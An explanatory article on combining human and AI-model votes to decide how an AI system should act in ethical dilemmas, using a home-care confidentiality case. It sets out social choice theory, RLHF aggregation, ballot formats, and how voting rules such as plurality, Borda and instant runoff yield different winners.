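# Voting on ethical scenarios: how human and machine preferences are combined, and how the method shapes the outcome

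## Putting an ethical scenario to a vote

Voting on ethical scenarios is a way of deciding how an AI system should behave when moral considerations conflict. Somebody describes a situation, lists the things an AI could do, and asks voters to choose. The voters may be people, AI models or a mixture. A rule combines their choices to produce a winner, which the developers record as the response they want from the system. The method is based on social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach one decision from their members' differing views. The theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on majority decisions in 1785, and took its modern form in Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951. Researchers began applying it to the ethics of machines about ten years ago.

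Take a constructed case. An AI system helps to look after a patient at home. It learns that the patient, who is competent to make medical decisions, is secretly skipping medication. The patient asks it not to tell the family. The AI could do one of three things:

- A: tell the family now.
- B: urge the patient to take the medication, and tell the doctor only if the danger grows.
- C: keep the confidence.

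Option A gives the family a chance to step in, and option C respects an adult's right to refuse treatment. Option B is a compromise between them, but it leaves the AI to judge when the danger has grown.

### From scenario to record

The organiser of the vote first writes the scenario, a short description for voters to read, and the options, here A, B and C. The wording matters because the same patient could be described as someone who is "secretly skipping medication" or who "has decided to stop treatment". The organiser then defines the electorate, meaning everyone and everything whose ballots count and the weight each carries. For the home-care case, the electorate might include patients, relatives, nurses, a sample of the public, or machine voters, which are AI models that cast ballots. Some machine voters vote as themselves. Others are proxies, meant to vote as a particular person would,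 or vote under a persona, a role the organiser tells them to adopt first, such as a Kantian or a worried relative.

A ballot is what a single voter submits. It can be one choice, a set of approved options, a ranking such as B over C over A, or a score for each option. The organiser may let voters discuss the case beforehand, and may keep the ballots secret or show them to everyone.

All the ballots on one scenario make up the profile, and the voting rule turns a profile into a winning option or a collective ranking. Under the simplest rule, plurality, the option with the most first choices wins, even if it has less than half of them. Other rules can produce a different winner from the same ballots. Finally, the organiser records the winner as the preferred response and may also note how close the vote was.

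### Why vote on ethics at all

There is no agreed way to work out the right answer and program it in, which would be the obvious alternative to voting. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer points out that logic, reasoning under uncertainty and strategic decision-making all have well-defined mathematical frameworks, while moral reasoning has no broadly accepted one.

Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, found problems with programming each of the three main schools of Western moral thought. Rules about rights and duties are easy to implement but may be rigid. Weighing consequences takes complex calculations that may go wrong, and virtue is opaque and needs long training with no clear criterion of success. They also noted that a strict rule can lead to an unacceptable result in one case and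 offer no guidance in another that its makers did not foresee. For example, "keep confidences" looks unacceptable once the patient is close to death, and the people who wrote the rules of medical confidentiality presumably did not foresee a machine in the kitchen that can count pills.

Greene and colleagues expected humans and machines to make many decisions together, in health care among other fields, so they looked to existing work on combining preferences. But they warned that combining preferences alone, as a plain vote does, may lead to outcomes that follow no ethical principle or safety constraint. They wanted a "fusion" of preferences, values and principles in which preferences could not override the principles. Under this approach, a principle might rule out option A or option C, however many people favoured it.

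Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, observed that some people think it wrong to lie to protect a family member while others think it obligatory, and that a successful moral AI need not dictate one true answer in such cases. They suggested that developers could adopt the values of one person or group, use only the values that everybody shares, or infer what different people value and combine the results. One way to combine them would be to model each person's moral values and have the models vote on the options. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for self-driving cars, using judgements on crash dilemmas collected by the Moral Machine website.

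### The 2024 case for social choice

By 2024 the practical question was how to train language models. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that drew on a workshop in Berkeley, started from the method leading companies were already using, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score, to match those judgements as closely as possible. They then train the original model to produce outputs that score highly.

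The fitting step assumes that one true reward function lies behind everybody's answers and that the differences between them are noise. If half the evaluators prefer A and half prefer C because they disagree about how much a patient's autonomy matters, their disagreement is treated as error. Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Constitutional AI, in which a model produces the feedback by applying a written list of principles, has a similar problem, because somebody still has to decide who has input on the list.

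Their remedy is an explicit voting step. In ordinary RLHF with rankings, one evaluator ranks the possible responses to a prompt. In their "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback", each member *j* of a jury submits a ranking *R*ⱼ, a stated rule *F* combines these into a single ranking, *R* = *F*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ), and the reward model learns from *R*. The rest of the training can stay the same, but because *F* is stated, anybody can ask why the developers chose it.

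A second version trains a model to predict how an evaluator with given characteristics would rate a response. The developers then draw a large sample of characteristics that represents the people affected, and aggregate the predicted ratings. The most radical version skips this training. When a user asks something, the system generates many candidate responses, simulates a vote among predicted evaluators and returns the winner.

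Conitzer and colleagues expect input from a broader group to make the system fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect more accurate feedback on questions of truthfulness, because diverse voters are less likely to miss something important. They support this last claim with research on voting to settle questions of fact, but whether the AI may keep the patient's secret is not obviously a question of fact. They offer no experiment comparing a system trained their way with an ordinary one, and they say that much research remains to be done.

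They also consider letting groups that disagree strongly each have their own system, as diners who cannot agree might go to different restaurants. That could suit whole countries, but it does little for the home-care case, where the patient and the family live with the same machine and disagree about what it should do.

### Baum's objection

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had raised the main difficulty before the position paper appeared. He was criticizing two older ideas, coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI works out what people would want if they were as smart as it is, and bottom-up ethics, in which an AI picks up its morals from those around it. But his argument applies to any vote. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has many aggregate ethical views rather than one, depending on how individual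 views are combined. The designer must therefore make three sets of decisions, all of them ethical, before anybody votes.

*Standing* concerns who or what gets a say. Elections usually exclude children, though about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. Future generations cannot ask for a vote, though they could vastly outnumber the living. Baum also asks whether violent criminals, animals and AIs should have standing. Giving it to AIs could let their copies outvote everyone else, but denying it may be unjust to some of them. In the medication case, the patient has the most at stake and the family will live with the consequences. The general public has a weaker claim than either but is probably the easiest to recruit as voters.

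*Measurement* concerns how to find out what voters think, which is difficult because people do not have one consistent set of views. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from minus 6 percent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing. Some of that spread came from differences in what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how people were asked.

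He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy. The patient's daughter could easily show a similar conflict, voting for C when asked whether patients have a right to privacy, but for A when asked whether she would want to know that her own parent had stopped taking the tablets.

Some writers would rather measure what people would think after ideal reflection. That requires someone to choose the process of reflection, and Baum doubts that reflection reliably helps. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong.

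*Aggregation* means combining many people's views into one decision. Suppose three voters rank the options A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by a majority. Counting how strongly people feel could break the deadlock, but then the designer must compare strength of feeling between people, and some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything else. One voter may regard a patient's confidence as inviolable, while another may think that nothing outranks saving a life. If both preferences count as infinitely strong, they can't be weighed against each other. Giving each person one vote is also a design choice. Microsoft's chatbot Tay instead gave more influence to people who talked to it more, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities.

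The designer cannot put these questions to a vote, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. Baum notes that women first gained the vote in the United States and elsewhere when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that designers who let society decide in the hope of avoiding ethical choices still make them. Giving people a say is still a reason to hold a vote, but a weaker one, because a vote can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views.

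Baum is right about all of this, but, as he acknowledges, it counts against voting in particular much less than it first seems to. A designer who programs in a moral theory has still decided who has standing, by giving it to one person, and a utilitarian must still decide whether future people and AIs count. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, calls these "morally risky design choices" and argues that anyone who designs a system to decide under moral disagreement must make them.

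According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), alignment "already implements a voting rule", often unintentionally, so developers who rely on ordinary RLHF are using one too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si, 2026) treats aligning any AI whose decisions affect more than one person as a social choice problem that the standard method largely sidesteps. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) compares systems that take no input from the people they affect to an extreme form of dictatorship.

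A vote adds visibility because its organiser has to name an electorate, write a ballot and pick a rule. If the organiser publishes all three, other people can inspect them and object. Announcing only that B won hides these decisions about as well as a reward model does. Even a published decision about standing needs its own justification, and the reply does not answer that part of Baum's objection.

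### A correct answer or a fair settlement

If B wins, one might claim that the AI ought to choose B, or only that the vote was a fair way to settle the matter among people who disagree. Robinson illustrates the difference with two everyday disputes. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. There is a fact of the matter, and their opinions are evidence about it. Carla wants to spend the holiday skiing and Dan wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken, and they need a compromise. It is not obvious whether moral disagreement should be treated like the first dispute or the second, even if one grants, as Robinson does, that there are moral facts.

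The organiser of the medication vote would run it differently depending on its purpose. If the ballots are evidence about the right answer, voters should judge well and make their mistakes independently, and better judges can reasonably be given more weight. If the vote is meant to give people a say, an experienced nurse's ballot counts for no more than anyone else's, and the patient's perhaps ought to count for more, since the decision affects the patient's body.

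The tests of success also differ. To show that a method finds correct answers, one must compare its results with answers from a source other than the crowd. Otherwise, as Baum observes, the crowd would be judging its own answers. Whether a method is fair depends on how it treats the voters and whether the losers can accept the result. Strong agreement among the voters doesn't establish correctness or fairness, because they may all be wrong, or the organiser may have left out the people who would have disagreed.

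The two aims are easily confused. In their 2017 paper, Conitzer and colleagues said that a moral AI need not dictate one true answer, and later that aggregation might yield a system morally better than any individual human, because individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes would cancel out. Aggregation can cancel out mistakes that differ from voter to voter, but it does not correct a mistake that most voters share. Robinson also worries that if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a popular vote would give us folk morality, about as accurate as folk physics. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks proponents to show that democratic methods would produce better decisions about AI, and that rule by experts could not bring the same benefits.

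A single method can serve both aims. A compromise may land close to the truth, as Robinson allows, and people may accept a method that treats their opinions as evidence if it gives each of them an equal say. A person or an AI can also be unsure of the answer but sure how to decide. In one of Robinson's examples, people disagree over whether a rule should require seat belts, and an AI could be uncertain who is right but certain that a compromise is the right way to handle the dispute. Similarly, a relative who voted for A could still believe that the family should know, but accept that B won.

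## Writing the scenario, the options and the ballot

A relative can vote for telling the family only if the organiser has put that option on the ballot. The organiser also decides whether voters may decline to choose, whether the question is about the AI or the people who program it, and whether voters answer with a tick, a ranking or a number. In experiments with people and with language models, decisions like these have shifted the result, in one case by 13 percentage points.

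### How existing surveys present a dilemma

The simplest design describes a situation and offers two actions. *MoralChoice* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,767 scenarios of this kind. Votes between two actions are easy to count, and no third option can split the vote with a similar one. But the home-care case does not fit this format, because the organiser would have to drop B. A voter who thinks the AI should talk to the patient first would then have to pick the less bad of A and C, and would be counted as supporting a policy she dislikes.

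Hota and Jokinen, in *Conscience conflict?*, wrote six longer dilemmas with three options each and asked for a written reason as well as a choice. In one, a guard at a pandemic barricade whose sister has arrived with a sick child can let them in, turn them away as the rules require, or sneak them in and hide them. In every dilemma, option A is meant to be principled, B follows rules or prevailing opinion, and C avoids responsibility. They put each dilemma to five open-source models ten times, which gave 300 answers, and sorted the written reasons under seven headings such as duty, care and utilitarianism. No model took the same kind of stance in all six dilemmas.

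It is hard to know how much of this to believe, because the results depend heavily on how the options are written. Turning the sick child away counts as "conformist", but a guard might do it on principle, to protect everybody inside. Each letter always stands for the same stance, so a model with a habit of answering "A" would look principled. Some of the wording is also loaded. In another dilemma, an engineer can save a collapsing bridge by cutting the power to a hospital. The option of leaving the power on includes the remark that "those workers shouldn't have been there anyway, some say", so anyone who wants to protect the hospital's patients has to vote for that remark too. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge the loaded wording and say other people should check whether the options represent the stances they intended.

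The written reasons improve on a bare choice because they give the organiser some chance of noticing that voters have misread an option. They also take a lot of work to use. One person coded all 300, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

### What a forced choice hides

Some surveys let people avoid choosing. The Robot Ethics Survey, which a Canadian research group ran online over about six years, offered Yes, Neutral and No, and required participants to write a reason or endorse somebody else's. One question was whether a driverless train should turn onto a side track, killing one person to save five. Only 37 percent of participants said Yes, whereas about 90 percent of people in an earlier study chose to divert when a human bystander controlled the switch.

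Many participants explained their vote by saying that the train should stop or that there ought to be a way to stop it. Others blamed the people on the tracks, and some objected that the question had nothing to do with robot ethics. The researchers interpreted these answers as protest votes. Counting the votes alone would not have revealed them, because participants gave "it should stop" as a reason for both Neutral and No. An analyst who read every No as a vote for individual rights over good consequences would have been wrong about many voters.

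The same thing happened in a separate survey with a human at the switch. Almost half the participants, 36 of 73, voted Yes for a reason based on the assumption that diverting the trolley would avoid the problem altogether. Both surveys sampled small groups of volunteers, students or paid online workers, and participants could see and adopt earlier reasons, so the 37 percent is a poor estimate of public opinion. But the reasons do show that people who reject a question often answer it anyway.

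A voter in the home-care case might think the AI should never have been counting tablets. If the ballot lists only A, B and C, she has to pick one or not vote, and either way the organiser doesn't learn about her objection.

How the organiser treats undecided voters can also change which option wins. Suppose the ballot offers only A and C, and of 100 voters, 40 want to tell the family, 35 want to keep the secret and 25 cannot decide. If the organiser leaves out the undecided voters, telling wins with 53 percent. If the organiser counts them, telling has 40 percent and no majority. If the organiser makes them choose and 16 of the 25 choose secrecy, secrecy wins by 51 to 49.

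Researchers often force models to choose in this way. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, published in January 2026, describes giving ChatGPT and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, dilemmas that people had already answered. When a model replied that, as an AI, it had no moral preferences, the researchers sent a standard follow-up message asking it to choose from the available options. That makes sense in a study that needs an answer to compare with a human one, but in a vote it would record a choice for a model that had abstained.

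### Indecision in people and models

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested what happens when models can decline to decide. They used 14 questions that earlier researchers had put to people. Each describes two patients who need the same kidney and gives their ages, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many family members depend on them. Nine of the questions vary one of these facts and five vary several. Nine language models each answered the whole set 60 times.

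When the only options were the two patients, 17.3 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent for the eight models in the published comparison. In one question, both patients are 32. The first has one dependent and has one drink a day, and the second has two dependents and has two drinks a day. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the first patient in 98 percent of its runs, while GPT-4o chose the second in every run.

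Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it on questions of every kind. The models hardly ever used it. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, stayed well below the human rate. To test whether the models were avoiding coins in particular, the researchers replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare throughout.

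In a real vote these phrases would not be interchangeable, and a single box marked "Neutral" would lump together voters who want different things. A voter who asks for a coin flip is choosing a way to decide, and may be quite sure that a lottery is fair. A voter who needs more information wants the AI to find something out before acting. In the home-care case, the AI could ask the patient why he or she stopped taking the medication, so asking belongs among the options.

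Training helps only partly. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which were coin flips. The models began to express indecision, which none of them had done before, but more than 60 percent of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided.

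Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with a crowd, even though the crowd contains people who disagree. They argue that hospitals and other users would consult a single model repeatedly, so the spread of its answers is what matters. This argument works well for a tool that gives advice, but it also means that an organiser can't treat 60 runs of one model as 60 voters.

The choice of scenarios affects how closely models appear to match human preferences, and an organiser who tests them only on easy cases will overestimate the match. On questions where more than 90 percent of people typically agreed, the models agreed with them. On questions that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, most models often favoured the patient whom the majority of people had not chosen.

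### Hard choices, firm answers

An organiser could instead ask voters how difficult they found the decision. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu did this in *Crocodile Tears* (2025) with GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running each model 15 times. They adapted a moral psychology experiment that classifies choices by whether they involve a "sacred" value, one that people are reluctant to trade away. In a tragic trade-off, two sacred values conflict, as when a chief executive can afford either safer working conditions or less pollution. In a taboo trade-off, a sacred value conflicts with an ordinary one, such as safety with profit. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute.

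All four models chose the sacred value in every taboo trade-off and rated those decisions easy, with an average difficulty of 2.30. They rated tragic trade-offs 4.69 and routine ones 4.93, a difference that was not statistically significant. People in the earlier research found tragic choices harder than routine ones. GPT-4o followed this human pattern in 13 of its 15 runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only one.

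In the tragic cases, people had split about evenly between the two options. The models chose with greater certainty, although they rated the choices difficult. Hubbard and colleagues say that this gap undermines trust in the models. Harvard's Ash Center, where the project was based, went further in its press release, saying the decisions revealed a "hidden value hierarchy".

Finding a decision hard and then making it firmly is not obviously incoherent, since judges do it. An even split among people is also compatible with each of them being certain, so the human figures mix disagreement between people with doubt within each person. Sixty runs seem too few to support the charge of insincerity in the paper's title. But a machine voter's statement that it found the case difficult is a poor guide to how firmly it will choose, so the organiser of a vote would do better to repeat the question in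 different forms and count how often the answer changes.

### Who the question is about

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people give the same answer to "What should the AI do?" and "What should the company program the AI to do?" In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults and showed each of them one of four versions of a story about a runaway mine train. Four miners will die unless somebody diverts the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one. In the first version, a repairman stands at the switch. In the second, an advanced repair robot stands there instead. The third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. The fourth has the same programmed robot but asks about the engineers.

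| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. Mentioning the engineers lowered support for diverting the train by 10.4 points on the "should" question when participants judged the robot and by 13.4 when they judged the engineers. Chen and Xie describe these participants as more deontological, meaning more inclined to apply a rule against killing regardless of the consequences.

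The evidence is weaker when the comparison is with the repairman. On the "should" question, the differences between the repairman version and the two versions with engineers are not statistically significant (p = 0.23 and p = 0.058). The last two rows of the table are also close together, so mentioning programmers may matter more than whom the question asks people to judge. These results come from one scenario in one country.

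Still, the result matters for a vote on AI behaviour, because such a vote is meant to tell developers what to build. The question about the engineers fits that purpose best, and it drew the least support for diverting the train. A majority favoured diverting in every version, so a simple majority vote would have had the same winner each time. But under a two-thirds rule, the robot would have been allowed to divert the train only if the question didn't mention that engineers had programmed it.

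The two columns also differ from each other. Of the 1,002 participants, 132 gave answers to the two questions that did not match, and 89 of those said that diverting was impermissible but that the agent should do it. Some may have been careless, and others may have thought that every choice was wrong. A ballot with only one of the questions cannot distinguish these participants from people whose answers agree.

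An organiser could also ask other questions by accident. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on whether to report someone's misconduct, which varied how serious the misconduct was and how close that person was to the one deciding. The researchers asked models what would be morally right, what people would actually do, and what the model itself would decide. A voter who thinks the AI ought to keep the patient's secret, but expects most relatives to tell, would answer the first two questions differently. Asking "What would you do?" leaves it unclear which question the organiser wants answered.

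### Option order, labels and yes-or-no questions

Details unrelated to the dilemma can also change a language model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld, because the way researchers had presented the options had distorted the results.

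In the kidney experiment, when Dickerson and colleagues described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 questions (36 percent). GPT-4o changed its preference in one question and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. Shuffling the order of the questions did not change Gemini's choices either. Swapping the patients changed a model's preference only when they had different numbers of dependents. This suggests that order matters most where a model's preference is weak, but those are also the cases where one would most want a vote.

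Yes-or-no questions can also skew the result. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which language models consistently favoured inaction over action and answered "no" more often than "yes". Suppose that of 100 machine ballots on the home-care case, 40 favour telling the family, 30 favour secrecy, and 30 would be "no" whichever policy was proposed. The organiser could then defeat either policy by choosing which one to ask about, since "Should the AI tell the family?" would lose by 60 to 40 and "Should the AI keep the secret?" by 70 to 30.

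A preference for inaction is harder to remove, because voters may disagree about what counts as doing nothing. Keeping the secret looks like inaction if the AI carries on as before, but if the daughter asks whether her father is taking his tablets, the AI has to evade her question to keep it.

The usual remedy is to ask the same question in many forms and combine the answers. Three options can appear in six orders, so using two sets of labels and two wordings of the question makes 24 versions. Repeating each version ten times gives 240 answers from each model on one scenario. Using all 24 versions would increase Hota and Jokinen's 300 answers to 7,200. Applying two orders, two sets of labels and two wordings to all of MoralChoice would take 14,136 prompts per model before any repeats.

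This is affordable for machine voters. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* reports a total cost of about $200 for all its model responses, across several models and more than one wording. An organiser who needs to save money can rotate the options so that each appears once in each position, which takes three orders instead of six.

Testing many versions is harder with people, who would notice if they were asked the same dilemma 24 times. The organiser has to give different versions to different people, as Chen and Xie did. Their 1,002 respondents gave them about 250 people per version and a margin of error of roughly six percentage points on each percentage. Spreading those respondents over 24 versions would leave about 42 on each, with a margin of about 14 points. The combined total would be as precise as before, but the organiser could no longer tell reliably which versions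 had changed people's answers.

Averaging over shuffled option orders can also mislead. A model that always picks the first option will give A, B and C a third of its votes each, which looks like an evenly divided electorate. It would be more accurate to record that the model has no stable preference and count it as abstaining. Averaging over different wordings raises another problem. "Tell the family" and "break the patient's confidence" describe the same act, but voters who respond differently to them may be responding to something morally relevant. An organiser who averages over both has still chosen which wordings to include.

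### Five kinds of ballot

Suppose a nurse thinks B is the best response to the patient's secret, C is nearly as good, and A would be terrible. What she marks on her ballot depends on its format.

| Format | The nurse's ballot | Different ballots possible with three options |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | B | 3 |
| Approval | B and C | 8 |
| Ranking | B, then C, then A | 6 |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | B 8, C 7, A 1 | 1,331 |
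| Ten points to divide | B 5, C 4, A 1 | 66 |

A **single choice** records only her favourite. Somebody who also picks B but would be content with A casts an identical ballot. Recording only first choices is reasonable with two options, since picking one also ranks them. With three or more, it leaves out a good deal about voters' preferences, though it takes them the least effort.

**Approval** ballots record which options she can accept, but not her preference for B over C. They also rely on voters having similar standards for approval, yet some may approve only a perfect answer while others approve anything that isn't disastrous. A voter who approves every option has no effect on which one wins, because each gains one vote. The organiser can require a fixed number of approvals, but then some voters must approve options they find unacceptable and others must leave out options they like.

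The nurse's **ranking** shows the order of all three options but not how much she prefers one to another, so her slight preference for B over C looks the same as her strong objection to A. Unless the organiser allows ties, a voter who finds A and C equally bad has to invent a difference. Ranking also quickly becomes more work as options are added, since five options can be ordered in 120 ways. But with rankings, the organiser doesn't need to compare how strongly different people feel.

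**Scores** record how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. They can show that the nurse's objection to A is much stronger than her preference between B and C, which a ranking can't show. But an organiser who adds up the scores has to assume that one voter's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's. There is little reason to think it does, since some people give a 10 to anything they like and others never go above 7.

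The problem is deeper than careless scoring. Economists represent a person's preferences by a utility function *u*, which gives a higher number to a better option. If *u* fits all of one person's choices, including choices between gambles, then *a* × *u* + *b* fits them equally well for any positive *a* and any *b*. That person's behaviour therefore cannot reveal which scale is the right one to add to somebody else's. This is Baum's difficulty about comparing strength of feeling, and it can decide a vote. Suppose three people score the options as follows:

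| | A: tell the family | B: urge, then tell the doctor | C: keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Neighbour | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Patient | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 16 | 14 |

Option A wins, although two of the three people like it least, because those two use only the middle of the scale. If the organiser stretches each person's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 10, the totals become 10 for A, 13.3 for B and 20 for C, so the AI keeps the secret. But stretching assumes that the best and worst options are equally far apart for everybody, and the neighbour may in fact care less than the daughter. Describing the numbers in words, with 0 as "the AI must never do this", would make the scores easier to compare, but people may also differ in how readily they say "never".

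With **divided points**, each voter has ten points to share among the options. An 8 now means that the voter has put 80 percent of her influence behind one option, so the numbers are comparable as shares of a vote. They are still not comparable as strengths of feeling, because the neighbour and the patient each get ten points however strongly they feel. The format also doesn't record how good the options are overall. A voter who thinks B and C are both excellent gives them five points each, and so does one who thinks both are barely tolerable and A is worse.

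### People and models on the same ballots

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared people and language models on three of these formats: approval (of any number of projects or exactly five), ranking (of the top five) and points (ten to divide among projects). The human votes came from 180 university students, who voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects in Zurich. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 each voted 180 times in every setting. City projects are not moral dilemmas and both models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence about ballots than about current models' preferences.

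Students could approve any number of projects, and they approved between two and all 24, with a median of ten. The median was seven for LLaMA-2 and five for GPT-4, and the models' ballots were much more alike than the students'. When dividing points, LLaMA-2 often assigned more than the ten allowed. Yang and colleagues rescaled the points so that each ballot carried equal weight, which kept LLaMA-2 from gaining influence by exceeding the limit.

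They then checked whether each group ranked the projects in the same order whatever the format. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of projects and compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The average across formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Ignoring ties, two formats typically put about nine in ten pairs of the 24 projects in the same order for the students, and a little over seven in ten for LLaMA-2.

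The students' rankings agreed best with their results on the other ballots. GPT-4 was most consistent when dividing points, and LLaMA-2 was least consistent when ranking. Yang and colleagues suggest that divided points may suit language models better than rankings. If so, an organiser who wants people and models to vote together may not find one format that works best for both. GPT-4's consistency also didn't mean that it agreed closely with the students. In the vote for exactly five projects, its collective ranking had a τ of only 0.39 with theirs, partly because it strongly favoured transport projects. Telling each GPT-4 voter about one student's stated preferences raised this to 0.54.

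The order of the list mattered as well. When the researchers reversed it, LLaMA-2's new collective ranking had a weak negative correlation with its old one (τ = −0.2). GPT-4 was less affected by a reversed list, but reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. Neither model simply preferred the projects listed first, so the organiser could not have corrected the results by discounting the top of the list. The researchers did not test the students for the same effect. Each machine voter explained its choices convincingly, and the problem became visible only when the researchers compared the vote totals.

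## How the same ballots yield different winners

Suppose 100 people vote on the home-care case and each ranks all three options. The figures are invented, but they follow a familiar pattern of two opposed camps and a smaller group that ranks the compromise first.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A: tell the family | B: urge, then tell the doctor | C: keep the secret |
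| 35 | C: keep the secret | B: urge, then tell the doctor | A: tell the family |
| 25 | B: urge, then tell the doctor | C: keep the secret | A: tell the family |

Any of the three options can win, depending on how the organiser counts.

### Five ways to count 100 ballots

Under plurality, only first choices matter. A wins with 40 votes, against 35 for C and 25 for B, so the AI tells the family even though 60 of the 100 voters think that is the worst option.

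Instant runoff starts from the same first choices. If no option has more than half, the organiser removes the one with the fewest, passes its ballots to their next choice, and repeats this until some option has a majority. Here B is removed first. All 25 of its ballots rank C second, so C beats A by 60 to 40 and the AI keeps the secret. The 40 voters who put A first also prefer B to C, but their second choices are never counted because A stays in until the last round.

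The Borda count gives an option points for its place on every ballot. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0:

- A: 40 × 2 = 80
- B: (25 × 2) + (75 × 1) = 125
- C: (35 × 2) + (25 × 1) = 95

B wins with the fewest first choices, because nobody ranked it last.

The organiser can also compare the options two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each win and half a point for each tie, so B gets 2, C gets 1 and A gets 0. A wins under plurality but loses to both other options. Borda noticed in the eighteenth century that plurality can elect an option that loses to every other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

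With approval ballots, the option with the most approvals wins. The same rankings can make any of the three options win, depending on how many options each voter approves. If everybody approves their top two, B wins with 100 approvals, against 60 for C and 40 for A. If everybody approves only their favourite, the totals are the plurality totals and A wins. If B's supporters also approve C and everybody else approves one option, C wins with 60.

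Plurality and Borda belong to one family, the scoring rules, which award fixed points for each place. Let a first place be worth 1 point, a last place 0 and a second place *s*. The totals for the 100 ballots are then:

- A: 40
- B: 25 + 75*s*
- C: 35 + 25*s*

When *s* is 0.2, all three options tie at 40 points. A wins if *s* is lower, and B wins if it is higher. Whether the AI tells the family therefore depends on whether a second place is worth more or less than a fifth of a first place, which people are unlikely to have a moral view about.

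Instant runoff has a different weakness, in that a winning option can lose if more voters rank it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with 17 voters. Six rank A, B, C; five rank C, A, B; four rank B, C, A; and two rank B, A, C. C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters instead rank A first and B second, B drops out instead of C, and C beats A by 9 to 8.

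### When a majority's first choice loses

Borda finds the compromise that plurality misses in the 100 ballots, but with other ballots it can reject a majority's first choice. Suppose 60 voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. A wins under plurality and instant runoff because a majority ranks it first, and it beats each rival head to head by 60 to 40. Under Borda, B wins with 140 points, against 120 for A and 40 for C.

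One can defend this result, since nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last. Perhaps an AI shouldn't do what two fifths of the electorate consider the worst option. But the ballots don't show how strongly anybody feels. The 60 may think that B abandons a sick person and that C is only slightly worse. And the 40 can give B two points more than A only because C is on the ballot. If the organiser removes C, A wins by 60 to 40, so C's presence decides the vote even though every voter ranks it below B.

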